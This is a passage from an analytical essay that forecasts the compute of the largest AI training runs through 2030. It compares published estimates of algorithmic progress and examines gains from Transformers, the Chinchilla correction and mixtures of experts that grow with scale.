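The conservative scenario already looks too low. New Carlisle has cost more than $30 billion, though this may include buildings and power equipment that the scenario leaves out. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next training run to use 400,000 GPUs, but he gave no date. If that run used the same chips as Astra's and lasted as long, it would use 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about the same as the lowest figure in the table.

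The fraction u could fall as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning achieves only 5% to 20% of peak performance, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks. If half of the chip time went to reinforcement learning at 10% and half to pretraining at 30%, the average would be 20%, and the run would perform a third fewer FLOP than if all of the time went to pretraining.

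T may not grow much more either. Very long runs are unattractive because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. Heffernan breaks the yearly growth in training compute since 2018 into 1.7 times more chips per cluster, 1.5 times longer runs and 1.4 times faster chips. Together these multiply compute by 3.6 a year, or by 2.4 if runs stop getting longer. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5 times a year, which is close to the lower rate. Epoch AI warns that if runs stop getting longer, compute growth could slow after 2027 unless developers compensate by using more chips.

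### Projections for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI projected that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, extrapolates growth of 4 to 5 times a year to about 10^29 FLOP. The report describes this as 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time, which implies a starting point of 10^26 FLOP. A 1,000-fold increase from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would instead give 5 × 10^29 FLOP.

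The report considers five main limits on growth: electrical power, chip production, training data, latency (delays in passing results between chips) and money. According to the report, developers will probably keep overcoming the technical limits through 2030. Large runs will need gigawatts of power, perhaps spread over several sites. Synthetic data can supplement human text, which could run out before 2027. Investment is the report's largest uncertainty, because investors would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware before knowing what the resulting models can do.

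The next table projects the largest run from 10^27 FLOP in September 2026. The base-10 logarithm is in brackets.

| Growth a year | OOMs a year | Start of 2030 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.48 | 4 × 10^28 (28.6) | 1.1 × 10^29 (29.1) |
| 4x | 0.60 | 10^29 (29.0) | 4 × 10^29 (29.6) |
| 5x | 0.70 | 2 × 10^29 (29.3) | 10^30 (30.0) |

"By 2030" could mean the start or the end of the year, which changes the estimates by 0.5 to 0.7 orders of magnitude, almost as much as the difference between growing 3 and 5 times a year. At 2.4 times a year, the largest run would reach only about 2 × 10^28 FLOP by the start of 2030. If Astra actually used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, every entry falls by half an order of magnitude.

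Planned data centres could support the fastest of these rates for the next year or two. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. That is about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, which exceeds the roughly 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP that growth of 5 times a year requires by April 2028. A single run would reach that total only if Microsoft or its customers devoted the whole site to it, which they may not do.

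A 10^29 FLOP training run would require about 39 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, more than twice the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that world capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Even if it grows by only a factor of 3 a year, the run would use just 3% of world capacity after four years. The chips would exist, but one developer would have to control enough of them. If OpenAI's fleet keeps growing by a factor of 4 a year, the run would occupy 9% of it at the end of 2029, a smaller share than Astra's chips would have taken at the end of 2025. If the fleet grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the run would occupy 57%.

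OpenAI has been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading developers that together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. After that, quadrupling would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI was already dramatically accelerating economic growth. A slowdown around 2029 would have only a modest effect on the 2030 figure, but it would reduce the chance of crossing the threshold in each later year.

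### Compared with the uncertainty about the requirement

If physical training compute grows 5 times a year instead of 3, it will be 0.7 OOMs higher at the start of 2030 and nearly 1 OOM higher by the end. The standard deviations of the requirement distributions are much larger, at 3 to 7 OOMs. Suppose effective compute at the start of 2030 is 3 OOMs below a forecaster's median requirement, and the forecaster's distribution has a standard deviation of 3 OOMs. The probability that compute is sufficient is then 16%. Across a 0.7-OOM range of physical compute centred on the same point, the probability rises from 13% to 19%. Lowering the median requirement by 3 OOMs raises the probability from 16% to 50%, and increasing the requirement by 3 OOMs reduces the probability to 2%.

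## The assumed rate of algorithmic progress

The effective compute of the largest training run at the start of 2030 depends on its physical compute, assumed here to be about 10^29 FLOP, and on G(t), the gain in algorithmic efficiency by then. Estimates of that gain range from about 1.3x to more than 50x a year. The table converts five rates into OOMs, relative to algorithms at the start of 2026.

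| Yearly gain | OOMs a year | OOMs by the start of 2030 | OOMs by the end of 2030 | Effective compute of a 10^29 FLOP run at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 3x | 0.48 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 10^30.9 |
| 6x | 0.78 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 10^32.1 |
| 10x | 1.00 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 10^33.0 |
| 50x | 1.70 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 10^35.8 |

Over the four years to the start of 2030, algorithmic progress of 10x a year rather than 3x adds 2.1 orders of magnitude to effective compute. Physical compute growth of 5x a year rather than 3x adds only 0.9. If a forecaster's median requirement is 10^32 FLOP with 2026 algorithms, and the standard deviation is 3 orders of magnitude, the faster algorithmic progress raises the chance that the run is large enough from 36% to 63%.

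The rate matters even more with an older reference year. A compute requirement based on 2020 algorithms has to be adjusted for ten years of efficiency gains by 2030, which total 4.8 OOMs at 3x a year and 10 OOMs at 10x. More than half of those years have passed, but researchers still disagree about how much efficiency improved during them.

### Fitting a scaling law to published models

The best-known estimate, about 3x a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for language models published between 2012 and 2023 and had enough information to use 231 of them. They began with the scaling law behind the Direct Approach, in which the loss falls as the number of parameters N and training tokens D grow. They then let each parameter and each token count for more in later years:

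L = E + A / (N × e^(g₁t))^α + B / (D × e^(g₂t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference year, and g₁ and g₂ are the rates at which parameters and data become more productive. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well they predicted results left out of the fit. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), which is equivalent to effective compute growing 2.8x a year (1.8x to 5.3x).

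This interval assumes that one version of the formula is right. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues pooled their ten best versions, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or from about 250x to 1.6x a year. Compounding their central rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, but their data don't show even a 10,000-fold gain, because nobody in 2014 trained a model with an enormous budget. Epoch AI adds in its summary of the paper that compute and algorithms improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. The estimate also covers only pretraining.

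### When better algorithms and larger budgets go together

The fitted formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can bias the result. Developers decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work, so the quality of a lab's algorithms may be related to how much compute it uses.

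In an example with invented numbers, two labs each improve their algorithms by 0.5 OOMs a year, or about 3x. A model's score is the logarithm of its training compute plus the quality of its algorithms in OOMs. The lab with the larger budget also has the better algorithms.

| Lab and year | Log of compute | Algorithm quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lab, year 0 | 24.0 | 0 | 24.0 |
| Large lab, year 0 | 25.0 | 0.5 | 25.5 |
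| Small lab, year 1 | 24.6 | 0.5 | 25.1 |
| Large lab, year 1 | 25.6 | 1.0 | 26.6 |

An analyst can see the compute and the scores but not the quality of the algorithms. Comparing the labs in year 0, she concludes that ten times more compute adds 1.5 points, but it really adds 1. Each lab's compute grows by 0.6 OOMs over the year, so she expects compute alone to add 0.9 points. The scores rise by 1.1, which leaves 0.2 points for better algorithms. At 1.5 points per OOM, that is 0.13 OOMs of algorithmic progress, or 1.4x a year, less than half the true rate. If instead the large lab's algorithms were 0.5 OOMs worse than the small lab's, the same method would give 1.6 OOMs, or 40x a year.

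Companies with larger datasets could have better or worse algorithms. Whitfill suggests that companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers. But a company with better algorithms may be able to release the leading model on a modest budget and have no reason to spend more. He simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper. With a correlation of 0.5 between algorithm quality and dataset size, true progress of 45% a year appeared to be 16.5%, and with a correlation of −0.5 it appeared to be 93%. These results depend on how much he assumed algorithms differ between companies.

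He also found a hint that the published rate is too high. The exponent β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. If selection bias explains the whole difference, the logarithm of the annual growth factor is about nine times too high, so 3x a year would become 1.13x, and four years of progress would add only 0.2 OOMs. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, including the size of the models. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 paper, wrote for Epoch AI that the criticism is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He and Whitfill have since called for better evidence, including experiments, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

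### Using capability scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a method that avoids some of this bias. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, an approach that Epoch AI also uses for its Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

S = k × ln F + q

where S is the score, F the training compute, q the quality of the algorithms and data, and k the amount by which extra compute raises the score. They estimated k within families of models that one developer had trained in several sizes with the same recipe, so differences between labs couldn't distort it. On average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

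Avoiding the bias leaves a very small sample, because only three model families had enough data. All three are versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. LLaMA 2 alone gives 4x a year and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20x, and the 95% intervals for the three families run from 1x to 50x. The team is suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the highest q instead of those with the highest scores, the central estimate rose to 9x.

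An error in k matters less for forecasts that derive the compute requirement from capability trends than for those that derive it from the brain. The best models' scores have risen by about 0.55 a year. If k is 0.168, that means effective compute has grown by 1.4 OOMs a year from hardware and algorithms together. If k is 0.12, the LLaMA 3.1 value, it has grown by 2.0 OOMs a year. But a lower k also means that reaching any higher score takes more effective compute. A system 1.65 points better than today's best needs 4.3 OOMs more in the first case and 6.0 in the second, so at the current trend it arrives in three years either way. In a forecast based on capability trends, an error in the rate of algorithmic progress is therefore largely offset by the change in the requirement, as long as physical compute keeps growing at its usual pace. A requirement derived from the brain doesn't depend on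 k, so it doesn't offset the error.

### Catching up with earlier models

The highest estimates measure how quickly developers can match what another developer has already done. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute grouped models from 2023 to 2025 into levels by their score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level, he tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it. The median fall across levels was 16x a year, and an average weighted by his judgement was about 60x. He expects a fall of about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

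Scher points out that this isn't the rate at which algorithms improve the best models. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is achievable, and they can train on text generated by the model they are trying to match. In one of his examples, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out about 7.5 months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a 40x reduction in compute per year.

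The results are sensitive to individual models. Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute. The field almost certainly did not become an order of magnitude more efficient that week, yet the trend for this score is 30,000x a year, compared with only 2x for a score of 50. A commenter objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B had used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, which is the second pattern in Whitfill's argument. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The same commenter still predicted that the compute needed to reach a given score would fall roughly 13-fold over the next year, so even a critic considered 3x too low for catching up.

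### What counts as an algorithmic gain

Developers tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, and some of that improvement doesn't carry over to other work. Ho thinks this should lower estimates only slightly, because models generalise to some extent.

Better training data is a larger complication. Ho thinks it accounts for much of the measured progress, citing the researcher Beren Millidge and the billions of dollars that developers spend on data. These gains should count towards effective compute, but they may be limited to the tasks the data cover. Training on a large collection of solved maths problems, for example, could raise a model's average benchmark score without bringing automated AI research much closer.

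Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, exaggerates progress more directly. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. That looks like a 33-fold gain if the compute used to train BERT is left out. The developer of the most capable model has no better model to distill, so this saving doesn't help it reach a new capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate for this reason, though developers often don't disclose which models they distilled.

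Most compute estimates also leave out post-training. If post-training grows from almost nothing to half of all training compute in a year when algorithms improve 3x, an analyst who counts only pretraining will measure a 6x improvement. Scher thinks post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of the models he analyzed, though Grok 4 is an exception.

One-off gains can also inflate the rate. The first reasoning models reduced the compute needed roughly tenfold. Averaged over two years, that gain adds 0.5 OOMs a year, which raises a rate of 3x a year to nearly 10x. Sustaining that rate until 2030 would require another innovation of the same size every two years.

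Finally, some supposed algorithmic gains are already included in estimates of physical compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company whose chips fall from 60% to 40% of peak performance when it builds a larger cluster. Its engineers then get them back to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5x algorithmic improvement, but a forecaster who assumes chips run at a constant share of their peak has already counted it.

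The essay, whose writer says he is no expert on the subject, estimates that the core learning algorithms have improved by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes two larger changes, the adoption of the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a correction in 2022 to the balance between model size and data. He checks the estimate against nanochat, a recent program that trains a small language model to match GPT-2 at about 1/600 of what it cost seven years earlier. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for 6x of this, better learning algorithms for 5x, tuning the software to the hardware for 2.5x and better data for 8x. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of FLOP needed, by 40x in total, or 1.7x a year. This is a useful warning against assuming 10x a year, but GPT-2 is a weak model, and gains may be larger for more capable ones.

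Ho's best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he admits that these numbers might change from day to day. One of his comparisons implies a lower rate of 2x to 5x a year. It compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute and does much better on the benchmark MMLU. He also doubts that new algorithms alone made DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, as 10x a year over almost six years would imply. Better data may explain part of the gap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that some innovations save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, which may also explain part of it.

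The estimates therefore measure different things:

| Estimate | What falls each year | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Compute saved by core learning algorithms alone since 2018 | 1.3x | None given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 1.8x to 5.3x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed capability score, based on the best undistilled models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
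| Ho's judgement for Epoch AI | All training compute for a fixed capability | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | Compute of the cheapest model to match an earlier one | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x, around a judgement of 20x |

Ho's interval is wide enough to affect a forecast for 2030. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is about 0.55 OOMs a year. If the true rate also stays constant, the standard deviation grows to 2.2 OOMs after four years, compared with 1 OOM in the earlier example of uncertain growth. For a median requirement 4 OOMs out of reach and a σ_R of 3 OOMs, this raises the chance of crossing the threshold from 10% in that example to 14%.

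### How Cotra set her rate

Cotra based her rate mainly on one study of image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown retrained leading image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year.

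Cotra thought progress toward a transformative model would be slower and assumed a halving time of 2 to 3 years, or about 1.3x a year. In the passage Astral Codex Ten quotes, she argues that researchers can directly improve their results on a narrow benchmark, but can't do the same for a model nobody has trained. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She added that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model, and that some readers might reasonably adjust the rate upward instead.

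Scott Alexander considers this the decisive error in Cotra's forecast. He compares her 1.3x a year with Epoch AI's 3x and argues that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, with little left to gain, while the best AI systems still had plenty of room to improve. Most of the error came from the study's 1.7x rather than Cotra's adjustment to 1.3x. The study's rate accounts for 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, and her adjustment adds another 0.11.

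By Alexander's figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x a year, a difference of 0.47 OOMs a year. Faster algorithmic progress than expected accounts for about three-quarters of that difference. The rest comes from physical compute, partly because neither model included the growing length of training runs.

The 2025 update of Davidson's model reports a larger gap, with 2.5x growth a year expected and about 12x observed. Both comparisons use 3x for algorithms, so the higher observed figure comes from physical compute, which the update assumes is growing 4x to 5x a year instead of 3.6x. The difference between the expected figures remains unexplained. The 2.5x matches the 0.4 OOMs a year that Cotra assumed from 2025 onward. She may have expected faster growth before then, but Alexander doesn't say which years his expected rate of 3.6x covers.

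Alexander is right that the rate was a large error, but calling it "decisive" may be too strong for Davidson's model. In the 2025 update, correcting the growth of hardware and algorithms moves full automation from 2040 to late 2034, while lowering the compute requirement moves it to 2032. Alexander cites another recalculation that reaches 2030 using only Epoch AI's growth figures. The 3x that he treats as the observed rate is also uncertain. Cotra's rate was too low by almost 0.9 OOMs a year if Ho's 10x is correct, but slightly too high if Whitfill's first-pass correction is right.

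### Does the rate apply to a capability no model has reached?

Measuring how quickly a capability's compute requirement falls takes at least two models with that capability, built at different times. No model can yet automate AI research, so forecasters have to use a rate measured on easier tasks.

The choice of capability can change the answer enormously. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated how quickly the compute needed for image classification halves at different levels of accuracy:

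| Accuracy | Halving time | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9x |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5x |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7x |
| 88% | 0.67 months | About 250,000x |

Nobody would use the last figure in a forecast. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that it is so high because early models might need arbitrary amounts of compute to match the best current ones. A statistical fit avoids choosing a level of accuracy, but *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) notes that it does this by averaging over all levels. The resulting rate may not be right for the hardest levels to reach.

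Automating AI research is harder than any task in these datasets, so this pattern suggests faster algorithmic progress, but that wouldn't necessarily bring automation closer. If old algorithms scale badly, later ones improve on them quickly, but automation with the old ones would also have taken more compute than forecasters thought. Suppose a forecaster estimates that automation would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, then learns that those algorithms were so poor at research tasks that it would take 10^40. If, for the same reason, algorithms have since improved by 4 OOMs more than she assumed, her estimate for today's algorithms stays the same. Combining the original 10^36 with the faster rate would underestimate the compute needed today by 4 OOMs.

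Cotra's reason for expecting slower progress also still partly applies, since researchers have benchmarks for coding and mathematics but no direct measure of whether a model can run a research programme. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* makes this kind of adjustment explicit. It takes the rate for computer vision, 0.4 OOMs a year with an 80% interval of 0.24 to 0.78, and multiplies it by a factor for how much progress toward transformative models might differ. Nobody can measure that factor until someone trains such a model, so it remains a matter of judgement.

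The catch-up rates are the least suitable for forecasting 2030 because they measure how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first achieves it, not when someone will first achieve it. A rate of 3x to 10x a year is easier to defend. At that rate, a run of 10^29 FLOP at the start of 2030 would be equivalent to one of 10^30.9 to 10^33 FLOP with the algorithms of early 2026. Rates outside that range are possible, and AI systems that help with the research could raise the rate before then.

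## Algorithmic gains that grow with scale

Some algorithmic improvements save the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs, but others save more in large runs, and a few save less. A forecaster who applies a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress assumes that a method that needs a third of the compute in a small experiment also needs a third in a run of 10^29 FLOP.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, therefore defines an algorithmic gain as a function of compute. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C/f(C), then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain at that scale. A measured multiplier such as 3x is the value of this function at a single point. If the old method levels off before reaching a given level of performance, the gain is undefined at that level.

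### Steeper lines and shifted lines

A language model's excess loss tends to fall as a power of compute. Write the excess loss as A × C^−a for the old method and B × C^−b for the new one. The two match when A × C^−a = B × (C/f)^−b, and solving for f gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the two methods are parallel lines, with the new one a fixed distance to the left. If b is larger than a, the new line is steeper and the distance between the lines grows with C. Every tenfold increase in C then multiplies the gain by 10^(1 − a/b).

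Ho, Denain and colleagues draw the same distinction for capability scores. In their formula, S = k ln F + q, an innovation that raises q shifts the whole line up, while one that raises k makes the line steeper and saves more compute in larger runs. Their yearly rates assume that only q changes. In one version of their estimates, k does not rise steadily across three successive Llama generations (0.18, 0.20 and 0.12). This is a weak test because the sample is small and all three generations use the same basic design.

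### From LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach's team set out to explain the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated from published models. They began with ablations, removing one modern component at a time from a small Transformer (3.6 million parameters) and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Rescaling the network's internal signals before each layer instead of after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Using a modern optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters, instead of plain gradient descent reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Other changes gave factors of 1.2 or less.

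Multiplying these separate gains together predicts that a Transformer with four modern components needs 3.55 times less compute than one with their older counterparts, but the team measured only 1.33 times less. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part contributed.

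Next they compared Transformers with LSTMs, which process text one token at a time and dominated language modelling before 2017. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes on web text, tuned the learning rate separately for each design, and fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. A Transformer with components from 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, which the team regards as practically the same as the modern Transformer's. Even that small difference would multiply the gain by 2 or 3 over eight OOMs if it persisted.

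Third, Gundlach's team calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following a 2020 recommendation from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI to spend most additional compute on larger models. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that parameters and training data should instead grow about equally. The team's calculation assumes that the Chinchilla formula for the loss is correct.

The next table shows the values of the published fits at several scales, with an ordinary 2x gain for comparison. Only the first row of the Transformer column is within the range of the experiments.

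| FLOP with the older method | LSTM to Transformer | Kaplan to Chinchilla | Parallel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7x | 2.6x | 2x |
| 10^18 | 26x | 1.1x | 2x |
| 10^20 | 90x | 1.2x | 2x |
| 10^22 | 340x | 3.4x | 2x |
| 10^24 | 1,200x | 18x | 2x |

The gain from the Transformer nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in scale, because it grows with an exponent of 1 − 0.067/0.093 ≈ 0.28, and 10^0.28 ≈ 1.9. The gain from the Chinchilla correction falls and then rises with scale, so not every gain that depends on scale follows a power law.

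The latest version of the paper combines all three methods and reconstructs a gain of 3,360x between 2012 and 2023. The move to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of about 2.6 is roughly the measured 1.33x multiplied by 2x, a figure taken from other studies for a design called mixture of experts. Earlier versions gave different totals. One put the gain over the same years at 6,930x, which is still the figure in the paper's ICML 2026 abstract. It also put the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400x, with 91% from the same two changes. The share has stayed close to 90% while the total for 2012 to 2023 has halved, so the share is safer to rely on.

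A gain of 3,360x over 11 years averages 2.1x a year, but most of it came from a single switch from LSTMs to Transformers rather than a steady supply of new ideas. The Transformers' advantage then grew because training budgets grew about 4.2-fold a year.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Training the largest Transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The team extends the fitted lines about five OOMs to reach its 2023 figure, and a run of 10^29 FLOP is nearly twelve OOMs above the largest experiment. Small errors in the slopes therefore become large errors in the gain. When the team made the gap between the two exponents up to 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the estimated gain of 3,360x ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes always accounted for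 most of the gain.

The slopes could also be wrong because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. One setting that looks particularly unhelpful to the LSTM is its training sequence length of 32 tokens, compared with 128 for the Transformer. Earlier evidence was mixed. A 2017 study found that two kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs, improved with data at the same rate, while a 2021 study of speech models found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs.

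Machine translation offers a rough independent check. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) estimates the Transformer's gain from the results in the paper that introduced it. A small Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as an older system that took 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of 23x. A larger one trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP matched a system that took 1.2 × 10^21, a gain of 52x. Between those two points, the gain grows as compute to the power 0.29, close to the 0.28 that the small experiments imply. But the gains are only about a quarter of what the fitted lines predict at those scales. The task was also different and the older systems weren't LSTMs, so this comparison supports the finding that the gain grows with scale, but the size of the gain is less certain.

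The paper leaves out much of what developers have improved since 2020. It has no experiments on training data, and cites work that found most common web datasets were within 3x of each other in efficiency. It also excludes post-training, including the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning models. And it measures how well a model predicts web text, which is only loosely related to how well the model could do research.

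Algorithms have improved at a fixed scale by much more than the ablations alone suggest. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so none of this comes from replacing LSTMs. The breakdown of nanochat's savings in the previous section gave a lower rate for the same target, 1.7x a year, but even that compounds to about 40x over seven years, far more than the 1.33x from the four components. Better data and careful tuning of the whole training process probably explain much of the difference.

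### Mixtures of experts

The 2x gain that Gundlach's team assumed for mixture of experts (MoE) may grow with scale. An MoE model contains many sub-networks, called experts, but uses only a few for each token, so it can have far more parameters than an ordinary "dense" model that does the same amount of computation.

Tian, Chen and colleagues trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to measure this gain (*Towards Greater Leverage*, 2025). They compared MoE and dense models at budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The gain was larger when a smaller share of the experts was active, and for any given share it grew with compute. Their fitted law predicted a gain of over 7x at 10^22 FLOP for a model that activates about 3% of its experts. To test the prediction, they trained an MoE model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token and a dense model with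 6.1 billion parameters. The MoE model matched the dense one with less than a seventh of the compute.

That test isn't quite the comparison needed for f(C), because both models read the same trillion tokens. A developer with the dense model's budget might have reached the same loss with less compute by balancing size and data differently. But the experiments do compare the two designs at several scales, which most of the studies behind the 2x did not.

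Under the fitted law, at the sparsity tested, the gain grows by a factor of about 1.26 for each OOM of compute. A gain of 7x at 10^22 FLOP would become about 35x at 10^29 FLOP if the law, which was fitted over two OOMs, still held almost nine OOMs higher.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites this work and another study that estimates 20x at only 10^20 FLOP, and concludes that the MoE gain is strongly scale-dependent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* leaves the question for later work. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) offers a theoretical counterargument. It derives the same exponents for MoE and dense models when size is measured in active parameters, so adding experts may mainly shift the scaling line rather than change its slope. The measurements favour a gain that grows with scale, but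 they leave its size at 10^29 FLOP uncertain by at least a factor of several.

### Gains that appear late and gains that fade

Sanderson and colleagues divide innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mostly in large runs. They classify the Transformer (20x to 50x), MoE (7x to 11x) and sparse attention (4.8x to 7x), in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, as compute-dependent. The largest compute-independent gain is 1.7x. When these estimates are multiplied together, compute-dependent innovations account for 86% to 89% of the logarithmic gain, close to Gundlach's 88%. This agreement is only limited support for either figure, because the list is a short selection and gains don't multiply so neatly.

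They also trained two sizes of a small GPT-2-style model for 50,000 steps with each change. A figure below 1 means the change wasted compute.

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
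| The last two plus FlashAttention, a faster implementation | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The first two changes hurt the smaller model and were nearly neutral in the larger one, as the team expected of compute-dependent methods, but neither showed a benefit at either size. The supposedly compute-independent changes did help, although their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The table also seems inconsistent, because it lists a gain below 1 for sparse attention in the larger model even though the final loss was lower than the baseline's, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1. Two model sizes and a short training run can't establish a trend, but the results show that a multiplier measured at one size can be badly wrong at another.

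Larger experiments have also found that gains shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest ones trained the smallest models 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimiser, but the largest only 1.1 times as fast. A sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), describes a modified method that keeps a 20% to 30% speed-up at 1.2 billion parameters, with the advantage growing as training gets longer. So a small change to a method can alter how its gain scales. Forecasters who multiply together published speed-ups from small models will probably overestimate progress at the frontier, unless they include one of the rare methods whose gains grow with scale.

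### The reference decides how much progress there is

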